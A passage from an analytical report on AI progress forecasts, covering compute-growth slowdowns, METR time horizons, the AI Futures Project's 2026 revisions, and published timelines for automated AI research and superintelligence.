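More experiments bring faster progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A company that doubles its computing power half as often will therefore also double the quality of its algorithms half as often. If training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon obeys a simple rule:

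growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ measures how strongly a model's horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Their estimate of 0.454 means that doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. They cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, horizons would double about every seven months if compute grew by a factor of 4 each year, matching the doubling time METR originally measured. If compute grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, horizons would double every 20 months.

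To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added the company's own spending projections up to 2030. Under those projections, computing power stays near its old trend until about 2028, when growth slows. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

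Bigger projects take longer to build, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives as a further reason to expect slower growth. Crusoe planned to expand its Texas campus to 1.2 gigawatts over two years, and Meta's larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years.

A straight-line relation between compute and horizon fit the data reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude, though the largest models did slightly worse than it predicts. When Whitfill and colleagues tried a curve that allows for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The evidence for the curve comes from two model families, and they don't consider it decisive.

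Horizons have since grown faster than these dates assumed. If they had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, they would have reached a 40-hour working week around the start of 2028. METR reported a horizon of about that length for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Horizons have therefore grown almost twice as fast as the old trend, while OpenAI's computing power has continued to grow about fourfold a year, so the growth of horizons has not been proportional to the growth of compute. The difference may be due to reasoning training, help from AI, or uncertainty in METR's figures for how long people take to do long tasks.

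A working month is only about two doublings away from a working week. For the one-month milestone to arrive in 2033, horizons would now have to take about three years to double. That is possible, but it would take a much more severe slowdown than the one in the study. It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean for automation. Kokotajlo has wondered whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the required horizon might be as long as 100 years.

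### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In the spring of 2025, the writer Vladimir Nesov made a more drastic argument in *Slowdown After 2028*. It starts from the clusters that companies use to train their largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Its Texas site would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Over those four years, the computing power of the largest training cluster would rise about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year.

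Most of this growth comes from higher spending, because each dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. Nesov calculated that a leading cluster would have to cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 to stay on trend. Nesov considered the 2028 cost barely plausible and the 2030 cost unaffordable unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. Once spending stopped rising, computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year. Training clusters would have become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

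Nesov also doubted that companies could make up for slower growth in computing power by other means, such as reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. In one experiment, trained models did better than the original model when given a few attempts at a problem, but the original model overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggested that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do.

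The other doubt was whether there would be enough text to train on. Many large models now use only part of their network for each word, which saves computation but increases the amount of text they need. Nesov estimated that making the best use of a 2026 cluster could require 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and that a 2028 cluster could require 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets companies had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Repeating a text up to five times does little harm, but that would have provided only about 200 trillion tokens, half the estimate for 2026.

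The argument about money looks weaker now than it did in 2025. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, the largest on record. That would pay for more than half of Nesov's $140 billion cluster. Funding could still run out before 2030, but investors have not lost interest so far, and a shortage of chip factories may now be the more likely cause of a slowdown. A commenter on Nesov's essay expected such a shortage from around 2028. Another commenter used chip production instead of budgets to estimate growth after the slowdown and got 1.56 times a year, close to the 1.6 in the worked example.

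The evidence on training has also moved against Nesov. The rapid rise in METR's time horizons would be surprising if reasoning training could only bring out existing abilities. The rise isn't conclusive, because improvements in the models that reasoning training starts from may have contributed. Those models seem to be improving quickly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph in which models' ability to predict text improves much faster over the past year or so. A shortage of text has not prevented this, but Nesov expected the worst of the shortage at the scale of training in 2028, so it could still come.

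The year 2050 is when hardware would have repeated its earlier growth, not a date for advanced AI. In the worked example, if compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year from the end of 2026 and software keeps improving by a factor of 3 a year, full automation still arrives in 2031. If software slows in full proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it arrives in 2038. Most of Nesov's long delay therefore depends on software slowing too.

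Algorithmic progress would slow some time after compute growth did. The commenter who expected a shortage of factories thought that if companies stopped adding chips and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, slower progress would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032. Whitfill and colleagues' equation allows a rough check for a milder slowdown, in which compute grows 1.6 times a year instead of 4 times. If doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of discovery, the rate of algorithmic progress takes about a year and a half to halve. If doubling them makes discovery only 40% faster, it takes about three years. The worked example leaves out this lag, so it exaggerates the delay when the slowdown begins shortly before full automation.

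### The effect of delaying one training run

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a much smaller, recent interruption at Anthropic. It quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

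In the AI Futures Project's simulations, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. On average, that is equivalent to research running about 6% slower for six weeks.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. Larsen and colleagues argue that when a company limits training but not algorithmic research, unused discoveries pile up. Once the limit ends, the company can catch up quickly and may return close to its original path. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher with further training, so a new pretraining run might not be necessary. Anthropic does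 lose the extra help a better model would have given its researchers during those six weeks, but the model they already have is only slightly worse.

Waiting before using every new model for research has a larger effect, because the company falls behind again with each improvement. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff, would postpone full automation by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their agreement doesn't test the model.

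That model recently failed an important test. Less than three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate. The 2 to 3 days are therefore best read as "very little". The effect is small because a company that keeps experimenting will have better algorithms when it resumes training, and this doesn't depend on the model's exact parameters.

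A lasting chip shortage would reduce the number of experiments researchers could run each day, and they would have no store of unused discoveries to help them catch up. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considered rules that would leave companies only about 5% of their computing power for making AI more capable, starting when AI had fully automated coding. It concluded that if research were restricted to a constant share of compute, most of the delay would come at relatively low levels of capability. Such a restriction would therefore delay the first milestones after automated coding more than it would slow progress once AI was far beyond human researchers.

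### Whether AI labour can keep software on trend

A delay into the 2030s depends most on the assumption that software progress slows when experiment compute grows more slowly, however much AI labour a company has. With 6 OOMs missing and compute growth slowing after 2028, full automation comes in 2036 if software progress slows too, but in 2031 if AI labour keeps software improving ninefold a year without needing additional experiments. The number of missing OOMs also matters, because a slowdown after 2028 cannot delay automation that happens in 2027.

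Whitfill and colleagues tested their version of this assumption by adding research staff to the model. With staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth rate of compute reduced the growth rate of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so they concluded that adding labour makes little difference. But the test covers only human staff, and AI could increase research labour much faster than a company can hire.

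If compute growth fell from 4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the same formula implies that research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep horizons on their old trend. This assumes that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in software research, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Company spending suggests a weight closer to one-third, in which case labour would have to grow about 190-fold a year.

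Anthropic may have come close to the lower figure over the past year. If the speed-up its researchers got from AI rose from almost nothing to 3 to 5 times, while staff grew two- to threefold, effective research labour grew 6- to 15-fold. The company would have to repeat this every year until full automation, which seems possible for a year or two as models improve. Nothing suggests that any company could achieve 190-fold growth. In the formula, labour can also replace compute without limit, but if the substitution parameter is below zero, eventually no growth in labour would be enough to keep software on trend.

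## Published forecasts, from fast to slow

The delay a chip shortage could cause depends on how close AI research already is to full automation. Forecasts range from early 2027 to 2040 or later, though many of those dates refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's forecast is the most detailed and the easiest to check, because the group publishes its equations, its guesses and the reasons for each revision.

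### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows a leading AI company over time. Its main inputs are the company's computing power and human staff, and the forecasters project the growth of both in advance. Human and AI coders prepare experiments, and the company's chips run them. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, which raises effective compute. With more effective compute, the AI can do more of the coding and choose better experiments, so research speeds up.

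Ideas also become harder to find as research advances, and faster coding helps less once there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments coders prepare. According to ronbodkin, the company's computing power in the model grows about 2.8-fold a year.

To predict when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it needs. In December 2025 they guessed what time horizon, as measured by METR, an AC would have, and extended the trend until it reached that level. The result depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo preferred a curve on which each doubling comes more easily than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project reported that a steady exponential would make his AC date five years later, 2034, and that a steady exponential with the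 faster doubling time seen since 2024 would make it 2030.

Once AI does all the coding, the pace of progress depends mostly on research taste. Lifland currently estimates that a company learns four times as much from experiments chosen by its best researcher as from those chosen by a typical one. The forecasters also estimate how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better code. With Lifland's December estimates, this happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But the company also keeps adding chips, so progress can stay fast in simulations where better taste alone could not sustain it.

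There is little direct evidence on how quickly AI's taste will improve. The forecasters looked at how fast AI systems had gone from matching weak human performers to matching the best on other measures, but choosing experiments may not follow the same pattern. Lifland also thought the model made takeoff somewhat too slow, partly because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He put the chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

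### The revisions of 2026

The table gives each forecaster's median date for AC, after adjusting the model's output by judgement.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | 2032 | new model, with less help from AI before AC |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 | time horizons kept growing quickly |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 | estimates from coding speed and revenue |

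In December, Kokotajlo thought the recent fast growth in time horizons would probably slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep expanding reasoning training so quickly once it took up most of their training compute. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030, but he added a year and a half to allow for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

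The slowdown had not appeared by spring, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). METR's revised task set showed faster growth, and newly tested models continued the trend. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, based on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier.

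By August the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC. They added a method based on revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their preferred new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the uplift is U today and U<sub>AC</sub> when AC arrives, and the quantity U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait in months is

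D × log<sub>2</sub>[(U<sub>AC</sub> − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, U − 1 takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, so AC would come in May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, near the top of what METR measured in its flawed second trial, AC would come a year later. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, AC would come in November 2027. The full model allows uplift to grow faster as AI takes over more of the research, which makes the forecast date earlier.

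All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. The ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

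The August version also made takeoff somewhat slower, because it included the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms. Halstead slowed takeoff further to allow for obstacles the model might have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). He also capped some of the longest takeoffs, because AI would eventually speed up chip production.

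### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and that AI was perhaps responsible for 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. This was a large revision for Lifland in particular, whose median in August for AC, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

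They used several methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
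| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Trend in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The February date is the hardest to believe. It comes from few simulations, because the August model rarely produced a pace of 1.7. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR and Epoch AI have found much weaker judgement in open-ended research. The dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a pace of only 1.2 in May 2026.

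The straight-line extension deserves more attention, because it gives SAR by the end of 2027 even if AI doesn't accelerate research any further. That date depends on the recent pace being real and lasting. The trend in reported uplift gives a later date, even though staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. However, Lifland and colleagues think uplift may grow faster than a steady exponential.

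The figure of 1.7 depends on AI having caused 80% of the increase. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that there is much less public evidence for that share than for the increase itself. METR's multiplier for all developers was 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3, which would justify a much smaller revision.

Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, depending on the forecaster. They therefore consider it quite possible that AI will go from automating research to automating all white-collar work within the same year.

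### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes an imaginary company that automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its members' medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and says that other authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Progress could therefore be somewhat slower than in the scenario without contradicting the group's forecasts.

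Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about a year and a half. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters had meant to predict, but 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

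Later data raised the overall grade to about 75% by July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. The February figure of 65% was an average across categories of prediction, while averaging the individual predictions already gave 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. In their model, the combined slowdown delays the takeoff by six months to a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

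The newsletter Second Thoughts criticised the grade because, by the group's own estimate, AI was adding only 17% as much speed to research as predicted, and much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. An AI 2027 author replied that leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. The criticism seems right for a forecast of automated research, because companies can increase revenue quickly by finding more customers, even if their researchers work no faster.

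The scenario looked too fast by the August grade but too slow by the November estimate. When Lifland and colleagues reproduced the scenario with their model, overall progress reached 1.7 times its historical pace only in April 2027, so if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. If software provides half of overall progress, an overall pace of 1.7 times the historical one means software is improving 2.4 times as fast as before. Research may have accelerated suddenly in 2026, but the reversal also reflects a switch from the group's own estimates of uplift to METR's assessment of a single company.

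### Other fast forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the chip analyst Dylan Patel) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

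Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because both reward persistence and combining known ideas. Companies also care whether a method works, not whether it deepens people's understanding. He recounts an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since its central idea was already known.

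The transformer supports Patel's argument, because Gundlach and colleagues found that it beat the older design by a factor of six even in tiny training runs. Automated researchers with few chips could have noticed that advantage, but they probably couldn't have noticed the benefits of reasoning training on a model as small as GPT-2. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while a company may need thousands of chips to find out whether a training method works at full scale.

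Critics also object that most of the work in AI research lies in deciding what to measure and building the data. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that companies already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He and a Princeton student also used perhaps $100,000 worth of computing to compare training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvements in data came from better filtering and from text generated by models, both of which are the work of AI researchers. His answer is reasonable for the first stage of training, but less informative about how companies would measure judgement in a long project.

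Patel imagines that a year of automated research could bring as much progress as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That is about six years of progress in one, towards the fast end of what Davidson and Houlden expect.

Paul Christiano, who once argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be slow, now sees about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if companies don't slow down. He gave this estimate in a November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, shortly after joining OpenAI's board. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything, a far more demanding milestone than SAR. Such an AI could also do AI research, so his estimate implies at least a one in three chance of full automation by late 2027. The estimate doesn't give a median date for either milestone.

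Mowshowitz thinks SAR is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He thinks some forecasters are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### Middle forecasts

By December 2026, few prominent forecasters still gave a date in the middle band, 2029 to 2031. In August, Halstead and Lifland had medians of January 2029 and January 2030 for AC. Their dates for SAR could be no earlier, and both have since moved to 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, said that horizons had begun to grow tenfold a year and that this suggested a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly 2029. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training used a sizeable share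 of companies' computing power. In METR's November results, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

In 2026, Scott Alexander, another AI 2027 author, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he saw a 25% chance of AGI, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, by 2027. Those odds are consistent with a median in the middle band, but also with one in 2028 or 2035.

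Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold were similar before the events of 2026. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of them that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. It also extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to automated research, and fast-growing industries usually slow down long before they reach that size.

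Surveys have been less useful. The 2023 survey of AI academics, which produced medians of 2047 and 2116, got very different answers depending on whether it asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) put a more precise question to eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten people with strong general forecasting records. It asked how likely progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on a set of research tasks by 2027. Few surveys separate the date of automation from the speed of progress afterwards, as this one does, but 18 people are too few to represent expert opinion.

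### Slow forecasts

Several models have produced dates in 2032 or later. METR's simple timelines model, published in February 2026, forecasts that more than 99% of AI research will be automated by late 2032. Epoch AI's GATE model, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings. Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040, but with updated data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

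The history of that model shows the risk of concentrating on chips in a forecast. A retrospective by Alexander, quoted in a comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, found that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated software progress. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the figure was closer to 200%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for "full automation". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the date without defining the term. Patel lists Erdil's expectations for robots that fold laundry in the same passage, so full automation may well include physical work. The 2040 date should therefore not be read as Erdil's forecast for automating AI research.

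Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo more clearly about takeoff. He gives a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI working with a fixed stock of chips will improve itself by many orders of magnitude, making roughly ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a strong feedback loop is too weak to justify a higher estimate than his own. He could accept an early date for automated research and still expect automating the wider economy to take until 2040, because without such rapid self-improvement AI would have to overcome its other limits one at a time.

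Kokotajlo answered in the same debate that faster research would quickly remove those limits, including models' need for large amounts of data to learn. He thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, but could happen in 2028 or 2029.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, addresses speed rather than dates. He calculates from current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw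 no sign in September that progress was accelerating. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas for a related finding, that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it requires more research spending than the last.

The claim that progress has not accelerated now looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, so this doesn't refute Naam's view that the loop is weak. METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence against that view, because METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI.

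The best reply to Naam is that we can't tell from today's data how strong the feedback loop will be after full automation. While people do part of the work, better AI speeds up only the rest, so the feedback will look weak. It should strengthen as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates also imply a much smaller gap than Naam's, with the loop needing to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

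That reply doesn't address Naam's point about chips. Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, but computing power for experiments would still be scarce. Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest that holding computing power fixed could be enough to prevent acceleration. So even if Naam is wrong that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, he could still be right that runaway progress would require rapidly growing resources.

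The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating every research task would cause a sudden change. He was responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people would still have to do the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks. Many software teams now use AI to write almost all of their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models will have increasingly similar ideas.

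Narayanan is in effect predicting that full automation, meaning research that needs no human researchers, will be much harder than automating individual tasks. The software industry provides some evidence for this. But the work between tasks depends partly on research taste, and METR's tests suggest that models' research taste is improving. His argument would be stronger if that improvement stopped while models kept getting better at well-defined work.

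### The forecasts compared

"Not stated" means that the forecaster gives no figure or assumption with the forecast.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Speed afterwards | Assumed growth in computing power | Assumed need for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | about 2.8-fold a year | limits the gain from faster coding, but better taste helps |
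| Christiano | superintelligence | one in three chance by late 2027 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers | within about two years | about six years of progress in one | not stated | compares research to checkable mathematics |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | just under 50% in 2027 | TED-AI soon after | not stated | not stated |
| Halstead, August 2026 (since revised) | AC | January 2029 | at least six months to TED-AI in a quarter of simulations | about 2.8-fold a year | as in November |
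| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | about 2029 | not stated | reasoning training can't keep expanding as fast | not stated |
| Lifland, August 2026 (since revised) | AC | January 2030 | about two years to superintelligence, as of February | about 2.8-fold a year | as in November |
| Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | AGI | 2030 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| METR's simple model | over 99% of AI research | late 2032 | not stated | simplified from the AI Futures Model | simplified from the AI Futures Model |
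| Erdil | "full automation", undefined | 2040 | 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years | not stated | doubts that software can advance far on fixed chips |
| Naam | none | not stated | rapid, but not self-sustaining | must grow exponentially to keep up the pace | high |
| Narayanan | all tasks in most cognitive jobs | not stated | no sudden change | not stated | not stated; expects people to be the bottleneck |

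Seven of the twelve forecasts leave out at least one of the assumptions in the last two columns, although those assumptions can move full automation by several years. For example, readers can't tell from Dwarkesh Patel's date whether he would change it if chip supply slowed in 2028. The expected slowdown would hardly affect the date in the fastest forecasts, because they put automation in 2027, before the slowdown begins. It would have a much larger effect on how fast progress is after automation.

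### How independent the forecasts are

Several fast forecasts appeared within two weeks of METR's assessment in November, but they are far from independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment their most important single source. Dwarkesh Patel cites it as his first piece of evidence that AI is speeding up research, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for working with him on much of the essay. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) then shortened his timelines further in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, after hearing Christiano's interview with Patel. Mowshowitz complains that people who changed their forecasts so much because of one report should have reacted to the companies' own figures months earlier.

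The six methods in the November forecast also overlap. The filtered model uses METR's estimate for Anthropic, the trend in automation uses Anthropic's published figures, and the trend in labour uplift uses reports from staff. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, perhaps because it started large-scale reasoning training late, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters also borrow each other's models and judgements. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its simple timelines model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the model's date of 2032 is partly a test of the AI Futures Model under different settings. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time of coding uplift out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland contributed comments or discussion to Redwood Research's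 *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some points raised by an outside critic, the pseudonymous titotal, helped in developing its new model.

The sceptics share evidence as well. Naam relies on OpenAI's data about short research tasks, and Smith cites another commentator, Theo Jaffee, who uses OpenAI's data to make the same argument. Naam, Garicano and Imas all emphasise that progress requires ever more resources. All three draw on the same historical record, and it is hard to separate the effects of researchers and chips because both grew together over the past decade.

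Progress in mathematics is a more independent reason for a fast forecast, because it comes from different companies and doesn't depend on METR's confidential evidence. METR's time horizons are another, though they measure coding better than research taste. A similar assessment inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind would add more evidence than another forecast based on Anthropic.

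## What would show that limited computing power is holding progress back

The expected chip shortage is one of several things that could slow AI progress around 2028 or 2029. If progress did slow then, many people would blame the shortage, and they could be wrong.

A compute-limited plateau is a period when progress slows to the rate that growth in computing power allows, even though AI research labour keeps growing. AI could still improve quickly because companies would still be adding chips, but running more AI researchers would no longer speed up progress.

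A test for this needs numbers chosen in advance. One reasonable test would count a company as being on a plateau if, over a year, its research labour, human and AI together, at least triples, its software efficiency doubles no more often than its experiment compute, and teams that get more experiment compute speed up almost in proportion. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which only experiments matter, software efficiency doubles about as often as experiment compute. It would therefore double about every six months if experiment compute grew fourfold a year, and about every 18 months if experiment compute grew 1.6-fold a year. A company whose software efficiency kept doubling every six months while its experiment compute grew only 1.6-fold a year would not be on a plateau.

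In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring software efficiency by how much less compute a company needs each year to reach the same score on a test. They note that this doesn't measure the best score a company can reach. The compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best model's score stays at 75%.

### Other causes of a slowdown

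People could easily mistake a shortage of good ideas for a shortage of chips, because in both cases extra researchers achieve less and less. Adding chips will speed up progress if chips are the problem, but if good ideas are running out, even twice as many experiments will find few extra ones. Both shortages can occur together, because harder ideas often take more experiments to find.

A shortage of chips for experiments should slow AI progress both in mathematics and coding and in work that is hard to grade. If the shortage were instead of data, or of tasks with checkable answers, we would expect AI to keep improving at mathematics and coding but stall at the work that is hard to grade. Models can practise billions of times in simulated environments that score every action, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that real-world tasks don't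 work this way.

Progress can also seem to slow because models have nearly reached the top score on the available tests, in which case harder tests would show that they are still improving. Even before then, progress could slow on one capability index and continue on another because they use different tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end.

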